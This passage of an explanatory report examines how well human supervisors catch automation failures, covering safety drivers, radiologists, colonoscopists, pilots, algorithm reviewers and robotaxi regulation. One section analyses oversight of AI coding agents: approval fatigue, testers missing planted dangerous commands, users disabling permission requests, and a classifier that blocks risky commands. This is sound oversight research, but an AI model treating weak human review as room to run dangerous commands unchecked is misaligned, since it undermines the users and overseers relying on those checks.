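The likely explanation is workload. Each resident looked after an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter schedule and 6.7 on the longer one, because the hospitals had to cover the same wards with shorter shifts. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. Errors on the shorter schedule rose at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell at one.

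This supports the workload explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomised the schedules but not the number of patients, so hospitals where workload rose sharply may have differed in other ways. The trial also doesn't show that long shifts are safe. The unadjusted result matters to a regulator because it describes what happened when these hospitals introduced the rule, whereas the adjusted result describes a rule with enough staff to carry it out. A limit on safety drivers' hours could have a similar result if a company kept the same number of drivers and gave them more to do on each shift.

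The researchers would have reported a success if they had measured only sleep and attention. They found otherwise by also counting errors, and their records of how the hospitals adapted let them suggest a reason.

Hospital errors were common enough to count. At 79 errors per 1,000 patient-days, detecting a 25 per cent reduction takes roughly 2,800 patient-days on each schedule, ignoring differences between hospitals. Crashes are much rarer, so a trial would need about 24 million miles in each group, or nearly 500 years of full-time driving at 25 mph, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from two crashes per million miles to one. Staging failures on a track is more practical. A trial with about 130 drivers in each group could detect a halving of a 28 per cent miss rate, though it couldn't show how a company would adapt to the rule.

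A trial of the city's rule would raise an ethical problem, because the comparison group would be unproven cars with nobody on board. A more defensible trial would put a person in every car and randomise what else the company has to do, such as monitoring that person's attention.

### Does a favourable total settle the matter?

Even if good data showed that the city's rule prevented more harm than it caused, that would not be enough, according to Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that an automated car should be at least as safe as a human driver, but treat this as only one of several conditions.

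Koopman and Widen's main objection is that the total number of lives saved doesn't show who gets hurt. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that people might reject a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, despite the net 900 lives saved. Testing also puts today's road users at risk to benefit future ones, and that benefit may never come. Koopman and Widen add that courts don't judge negligence by totals, so having saved 1,000 lives doesn't excuse someone for a homicide.

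Koopman and Widen also explain how a favourable overall crash rate can mislead. Goodall estimated in 2023 that a partly automated car had an 11 per cent higher crash rate with the automation on than off. The car still had a much lower crash rate than the average American car, which lacked comparable safety features such as automatic braking. A company could present the comparison with the average car as proof that supervised automation is safe, even though its customers would have been safer driving the same car themselves. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The 11 per cent is an adjusted estimate from sparse data, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

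Deaths are also too rare to measure early on, so any early claim about net lives saved is a forecast. The United States has about one road death per 74 million miles, and a company would need some 220 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its death rate is lower.

Defenders of net-benefit reasoning can reply that the harms occur whether or not anyone adds them up. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that many people would die if society waited for nearly perfect cars, and that it should allow automated cars once they are even 10 per cent safer than human drivers. The people who would die during the wait did not consent to their risk either. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton compares testing with letting teenagers learn to drive on public roads, at first with an adult beside them. The public accepts that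 risk because everyone has to learn somehow and most people benefit.

A strict ban on moving risk from one group to another could also rule out safety drivers altogether, even if they prevented a hundred crashes for each one they caused. This is because a safety driver who brakes too often to protect pedestrians puts the people behind her at slightly greater risk.

The objection seems strongest when the company could easily avoid the extra harm. Pedestrians who face a greater risk because a company switched off the automatic brakes have a good complaint, whatever the total harm. The objection is weaker when the harm is small, widely spread and hard to remove, as with occasional needless braking.

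The two views can also be combined. Koopman (2024) uses the term safety constraint for a limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk. The city could first set such limits, for example by requiring that pedestrians face no more risk near a test car than near an ordinary one, and then choose the permitted option that causes the least total harm. Checking the limit would take more data than comparing totals, because the company would need a crash rate for each group and a fair human baseline for the same streets. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a poorly chosen baseline could make an unsafe test car look safe.

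## The same trade-off in medicine, aviation and the review of AI decisions

A radiologist can look at a scan again, and an official can reread a file before refusing someone a benefit. Experiments show that people in these jobs still often miss a machine's mistakes, which suggests that safety drivers don't miss failures only because they have two seconds to react. But doctors working with AI have done better than doctors working without it, so a weakness in the human supervisor doesn't always make the whole system worse.

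### Radiologists who see the machine's answer

Hospitals that use AI to read scans usually leave the final judgement to a radiologist, who may see the program's suggestion before deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to favour such suggestions over other evidence. Unlike a complacent supervisor, a radiologist with automation bias may study the scan and still agree with a wrong answer.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each scan and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

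| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Thomas Dratsch said this surprised him in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, and suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is in each answer. That should help when the system is unsure, but it would make a confident mistake more persuasive.

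These percentages are not rates of missed cancer, since a radiologist can choose the wrong category without missing a tumour. They also compare good advice with bad advice, so they can't show whether advice helps overall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the study measured doctors' responses to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. The simulated system was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases. Doctors who met errors less often might trust the system more and catch a smaller share of them, as the experiments on rare targets suggest.

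In a smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors each read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced doctors rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. The most experienced doctors rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way.

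With only 30 readings per group, the study can't establish that experts are immune. It also tested false marks, which are easier to check than missed aneurysms because they direct the doctor to a particular artery, which she can inspect and dismiss. When a program misses an aneurysm, it marks nothing, and the doctor has to find it unaided, as a safety driver has to notice a failure that comes with no warning.

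### A screening trial in which AI helped

The best evidence on whole systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, the AI sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the extra detection did not raise the rate of false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

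The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly succeeded, since the upper limit of the interval was an 18 per cent increase.

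Radiologists in the trial may well have suffered from automation bias. If the AI gave a low score to a scan with a tumour, only one radiologist read it, and the score may have reassured her too easily. The trial's totals include any cancers missed in this way, and screening with AI still did at least as well as screening without it. Every scan had at least one human reader, and the AI directed a second to the scans that seemed riskier, whereas a safety driver has to watch every mile with equal care.

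### Detection without AI in Polish colonoscopy clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. AI systems mark suspected growths on her screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is her adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced. The comparison excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the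 system. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall was probably not due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The evidence that AI caused it is weaker. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records don't capture, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

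The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and noted that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so age could still explain a little of the fall.

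In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou considered hidden differences between the patients a major concern. She noted that it was unclear whether the later patients examined without AI had been chosen at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

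The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because their detection rate of 25.3 per cent was also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although that difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload could explain lower detection both with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

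Even if AI was responsible, these doctors may have started searching less actively rather than lost their skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it would be strange for them to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues (2022) in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking growths in colonoscopy videos.

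### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates below can be compared within a row but not between the two countries.

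| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the unadjusted figure was 0.70. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 examinations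 or fewer in the last phase.

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors do worse without AI while they still use it on other days, and recover once they no longer have it. The studies also used different measures, which could matter because the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and may have missed mainly small growths.

A temporary loss could still harm patients. A hospital that adopts AI has no reason to remove it for months so that its doctors can recover. Its doctors will go straight from working with AI to working without it when the system breaks down or when they cover a shift at a clinic that has none. The Polish study is closer to that situation than the Norwegian one.

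### Which comparison to use

Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may have been doing worse than usual after working with AI. In their own data, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in examinations without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the same clinics before they had AI.

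Zhou replies that nobody can tell whether this affected the trials without checking if the doctors in each comparison group had used AI. At her own hospital in California, a three-month trial found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of examinations with AI and 41.8 per cent without. The difference was not significant, and her unit did not keep the system.

Finding more adenomas is useful only if it prevents cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors using AI also remove 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that turn out not to be precancerous, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

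### Pilots and the skills that fade

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. They supervise an autopilot for most of a flight and must be able to take over when it disconnects. Bainbridge predicted that operators in this position would lose the skills they need in an emergency.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills pilots lose. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with the usual automatic systems in one condition and steering by hand in another. In the hardest condition, they also lost the flight director, a display that shows where to steer, and had to navigate from basic instruments. The researchers recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course, according to *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight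 Safety Foundation.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Stephen Casner, the lead author, told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build and keep updating a mental picture of the flight, which he called "flat-out intellectual work." Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation.

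The study had only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they began flying automated aircraft, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But research in the 1970s had found a similar pattern in pilots returning after months without flying, who kept their well-learned physical skills but forgot procedures and lost track of where they were.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when the workload was low. Europe's aviation regulator gave similar advice that year. Casner's results suggest that this advice is only part of the remedy. A pilot who turns off the autopilot on a clear day but follows the flight director and the map practises the skills that last. To practise the ones that fade, she would have to turn off those displays too, which raises the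 risk of an error on a real flight. Airlines can avoid that risk by using simulators.

Better flying skills help only if the pilot notices that she needs them. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The crew had expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but it was in a mode that didn't do so, and they noticed the falling speed too late. The throttle was working as designed, so this was closer to mode confusion than to a malfunction, but the pilots faced the same difficulty as a safety driver during a silent failure.

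Pilots have some advantages over safety drivers. An alarm normally sounds when the autopilot disconnects, and an aircraft at cruising altitude is rarely seconds from a collision. A second pilot can also take the controls, whereas a passenger in a test car can usually only warn the driver.

### Officials who review an algorithm's decisions

When software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, lawmakers often require a person to oversee it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in these decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias".

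These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so it goes further than a rule that someone must sit within reach of the controls. But it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since training people about it did not help them notice what the aid had missed in Skitka's simulated flight.

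The Act has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Checking separately should make them less likely to make the same mistake.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green (not Marc Green, who disputed the official findings on the Tempe crash) argued that such policies can do harm. Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for human oversight. The least strict prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and the strictest require meaningful human input.

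Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do any of these things. He argued that the rules legitimise bad algorithms, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it. That person may also take the blame when the system goes wrong, as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

In a hypothetical agency, caseworkers deciding alone would wrongly refuse 300 of 10,000 applicants. An algorithm would wrongly refuse 500, and officials reviewing its decisions would correct 100 of those, leaving 400. If the agency could adopt the algorithm only because an official would review it, the oversight rule has led to 100 more wrongful refusals than caseworkers alone would have made, even though the review corrects some of the algorithm's errors. The same problem arises when a safety driver's presence allows an unready car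 on the road.

One reply is that Green's argument depends on the algorithm being worse than the people it replaces, and he acknowledges evidence that some algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than officials. If the algorithm in this example wrongly refused only 200 applicants, even a weak review would be an extra safeguard. Another reply is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may want a person to hear circumstances that the software never considered, and a reviewer who is poor at spotting mistakes in routine files can still do that well.

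The Swedish screening trial also shows that people and AI can work well together in high-stakes decisions. This supports Green's proposed remedy more than it contradicts him. He wants an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval first. The trial provided that kind of evidence for one screening method. Officials who review benefit decisions rarely have comparable evidence that their oversight works, and they may never learn which of the refusals they approved were wrong.

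### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents now face a similar task many times a day. An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands can delete data or publish secrets, so developers have made agents ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests led to "approval fatigue" with the company's programming agent, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

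According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither number proves that users are careless, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

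Anthropic measured attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. In the terms used for safety drivers, q was 0.86. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline compares different people, but it is consistent with fatigue.

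Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product. From August 2026 it replaced most permission requests on several of its plans with an automatic classifier, a program that blocks commands it judges dangerous. The classifier stopped 89 per cent of the planted commands. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same test, although false alarms are the usual drawback of a sensitive alarm.

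The testers would also have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers caught six of those, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If human and machine errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Instead, the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, as two people in a test car probably tend to miss the same hazards.

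Frequent permission requests can also lead users to remove the protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off altogether. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

An approval rule might work better if it required approval less often. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A user who has to approve all of them, and who performs like the testers, stops one or two of the dangerous ones. If the agent asks only about commands that the classifier flags, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the user sees about 109 requests. Roughly one in 12 of these is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before.

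She would probably pay more attention to those requests. But if she still approved 86 per cent of the dangerous ones, she would again stop only about one, whereas the classifier on its own would have blocked nine. Asking less often therefore improves safety only if users become much better at refusing or can't approve the most dangerous commands at all. Anthropic has taken the second approach for some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself.

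### How the jobs differ

More time helps only if the supervisor has a reason to use it. The programmer could study a command for ten minutes, but she has no signal showing which of the day's commands need that much attention. Feedback is also slower in some of these jobs than in others. A safety driver usually sees within seconds whether the car handled a situation safely, while a radiologist may not find out for two years that she missed a tumour, or may never find out.

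| Human supervisor | Time available | How often there is something to catch | Feedback after a miss | Can the error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | About 2 seconds in a silent failure | From once in 13 miles to once in tens of thousands | Immediate if there is a crash, often none if there is not | Not if someone is killed or badly hurt |
| Radiologist reading breast scans with AI | Minutes, limited by workload | Cancer in 7 or 8 of every 1,000 women screened | Months or years later, if at all | Partly, since doctors may find the cancer later, at a worse stage |
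| Doctor doing a colonoscopy | Several minutes of inspection | Adenomas in roughly a quarter to a half of patients | Usually none | Often, if a later examination finds the growth in time |
| Airline pilot | Seconds near the ground, often minutes at cruising height | Very rarely | Quick, if the pilot checks the right instrument | Usually at height, often not near the ground |
| Official reviewing an algorithm's decision | Minutes to days | Depends on the algorithm, and the agency may not know | Only if the person appeals or complains | Often on appeal, but not the hardship in the meantime |
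| Programmer approving an agent's commands | No fixed limit, but often seconds in practice | Rarely among many harmless requests | Quick if something breaks, perhaps never if data leaks | Yes with a backup, no once a secret is public |

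## Keep, remove or move the human: the choices open to regulators

A programmer who tires of approving commands can switch the requests off, but a robotaxi company can't remove the safety driver where the law requires one. Some regulators want to keep a safety driver in every car, while others would remove the driver once the car is good enough. A regulator could also keep the driver only while the company can show that the driver is paying attention, or move the driver to a control room.

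### Minneapolis and the person in the seat

On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted 7–6 to require a "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every robotaxi, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. The monitor would have needed a driver's licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would have earned at least the minimum wage, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. The council needed nine votes to override him but got only seven on 15 October, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The ordinance, due to start in October 2027, therefore never took effect.

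Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote it, said it was about public safety and about protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation. These aims call for different rules, because requiring a monitor can protect employment even if the monitor falls asleep and no one is safer. The conditions FOX 9 lists fit the employment aim better, since none concerns whether the monitor is watching the road. FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* reports that after the veto, Wonsley said protecting workers was also the basis of the ordinance and promised another resolution on rideshare jobs if the override failed.

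The ordinance might have protected those jobs without creating any for monitors. Waymo called it "a de facto ban". If the company had stayed away, its would-be passengers would have kept riding with human drivers. The effect on safety would then have depended on how those drivers compare with driverless cars, not on how attentive a monitor is.

The safety argument for a human monitor is strongest in places where the car is new. Aisha Chughtai, then vice president of the Minneapolis City Council, said the city shouldn't allow experimentation with driverless vehicles on its residents, as Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* reported. Most of Waymo's driverless record comes from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it includes little evidence about snow. But that is a reason for a temporary monitor, for the first winter or the first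 few million miles. Waymo had already begun testing in the area with fewer than ten cars, all with a driver in the front seat, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*.

A monitor with a steering wheel could also move a stalled car or pull out of an ambulance's way. The ordinance could therefore help with emergency response, which Frey complained it ignored. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, told developers in July 2026 that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Moving the car for them may be the most dependable benefit of a monitor, because she doesn't need to be vigilant to hear a siren or a shouting firefighter.

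Frey objected mainly that a monitor takes away what some riders want from a driverless car. In CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, he cited two problems that a count of crashes would not include: drivers cancelling on disabled people because of a wheelchair or service animal, and passengers' fear of assault.

### Operators in heavy trucks

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The Minnesota Senate's *SF 4381 Summary* describes a bill that would have required an operator able to monitor the vehicle and intervene in any commercial autonomous vehicle carrying passengers or goods. *H. F. No. 4216*, a Minnesota House bill by Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues (2026), defined the operator as a properly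 licensed person in the driver's seat. It would also have set up an advisory board on labour and small businesses, so jobs were part of its purpose too. By September 2026, Minnesota still had no law on autonomous cars, according to Rogelberg.

The case for a person on board is stronger for trucks than for cars in one respect, because each failure the operator catches is likely to have caused more harm. A fully loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 18 times as much as a 4,500-pound car, so it has about 18 times the kinetic energy at the same speed. But people are most likely to stop watching during monotonous work such as long motorway journeys, so a truck operator may catch a smaller share of failures. A bill that only requires a licensed person to sit in the truck doesn't address this problem.

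California's 2026 rules lifted the state's ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. Companies still have to test these vehicles with someone behind the wheel before they can test them without a driver.

### Removing the person once the car is good enough

Waymo's goal of running its cars with nobody in the driver's seat goes back to an early trial at Google. In 2012 Google lent prototypes to employees outside the project for motorway commutes, on condition that they watched the road the whole time. Cameras in the cars showed that they soon stopped watching. Google later described one employee who turned round at about 65 mph to look in the back for a laptop to charge his phone. The company gave up on a car that its owner would have to supervise and set out to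 build one that needed no driver.

The trial is a good argument against relying on ordinary owners but a much weaker one against professional safety drivers, whom Google went on using for years. Google published anecdotes from the trial but no rate of missed failures.

Much better evidence now exists on how the finished product performs. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they studied.

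Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent because of chance alone. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent reporting to police might explain San Francisco's smaller gap.

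Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, and the researchers left freeways out of the human figures too. The comparison is therefore fair, but it doesn't apply to freeways, where people have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. The cars also often drove empty, so the finding that they had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes partly reflects having fewer people inside to hurt. Fifty million miles is too few to compare deaths.

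None of these limits seems large enough to reverse the main result. But that result compares a driverless Waymo with a human driver, while the question in Minneapolis is how a driverless Waymo compares with one that has a monitor. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened under human supervision, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for supervised driving.

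The driverless figures give a rough estimate of what monitors would cost per crash prevented. If monitors had prevented a quarter of the 64 crashes and caused none, they would have prevented 16, or one every 3.1 million miles. A quarter may be too high, because Teoh and colleagues found that self-driving cars were seldom the main contributor to their crashes. Driving 3.1 million miles at 25 mph takes about 125,000 hours, which at $16 an hour comes to $2 million in wages for each crash prevented, not counting pay for time spent in a waiting car.

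Most of those crashes would have injured nobody, so this is an expensive way to improve safety. Someone who wants to protect jobs would count the same $2 million as a benefit. The monitor would reduce safety only if she caused more crashes than she prevented, and nobody has shown that she would.

### Robotaxis with monitors on board

Tesla has run robotaxis both with and without monitors, but its record may not show what difference a monitor makes. When the service began in Austin in June 2025, each car had a trained monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives the most recent count in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Using NHTSA's reports up to September, it counted 19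 crashes with monitors on board and 24 without.

| Fleet | Person on board | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, July to November 2025 | Monitor | About 500,000 | 9 reported to NHTSA | 55,000 |
| Tesla, January to September 2026 | None | Nearly 2 million | 24 reported to NHTSA | About 80,000 |
| Waymo, 2021 to 2024 | Safety driver | Not published | 25 police-reportable | Unknown |
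| Waymo, 2021 to 2024 | None | About 50 million | 64 police-reportable | About 780,000 |
| Human drivers, same areas as Waymo | Driver | 222 billion | Police-reported | About 250,000 |

Tesla's figures are not comparable with the rest of the table, because they include scrapes too minor to report to the police. If only 22 per cent of Tesla's driverless crashes were police-reportable, as in the study by Teoh and colleagues, the rate would be one in about 380,000 miles, better than the human drivers' record. If all of them were, the rate would be much worse. The true share is probably between the two, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025.

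Tesla's cars appear to have crashed less often without monitors than with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, with only nine crashes in the monitored period. Even a real difference wouldn't show that monitors cause crashes, because the driverless cars ran later software on routes that Tesla had judged them ready for. A company puts monitors in the cars it trusts least, which creates a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The standard example is that patients in intensive care die more often than other patients because they were sicker to begin with.

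NHTSA had recorded eight crashes of Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab by November 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, divided them into four driverless crashes and four with human supervision. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* lists two crashes with reported injuries, both in the supervised group. But the supervised cars were test vehicles, three of them on highways, one at 53 mph. The driverless cars were in Austin's robotaxi service and crashed at 5 mph or less. AutoGuide adds that one of the four "driverless" cars had a safety monitor on board, so the division between driverless and supervised crashes is also unreliable.

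Motorhead interprets the latest figures as a decline in safety because driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. But mileage was also growing. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's total in July. If that total reached nearly 2 million by the end of September, mileage grew faster than crashes.

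Tesla's own claims need as much care. Its first robotaxi safety report, in October, said its driverless cars had injured nobody in 3.11 million miles. According to the Russian-language article *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused nine injuries over the same distance. But The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from September about a car that hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A rider later said they had sought medical care. One injury would still be far fewer than nine, but Tesla's estimate is harder to check because it depends on whether the company compared its slow city trips with human driving on similarly slow streets.

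### Requiring attention in place of presence

The NTSB and Koopman would let a company test with a person on board only if it takes steps to keep that person attentive. The Tempe crash is the best evidence for their view, since Uber had a driver, a camera and a ban on phones, but almost nobody looked at the recordings.

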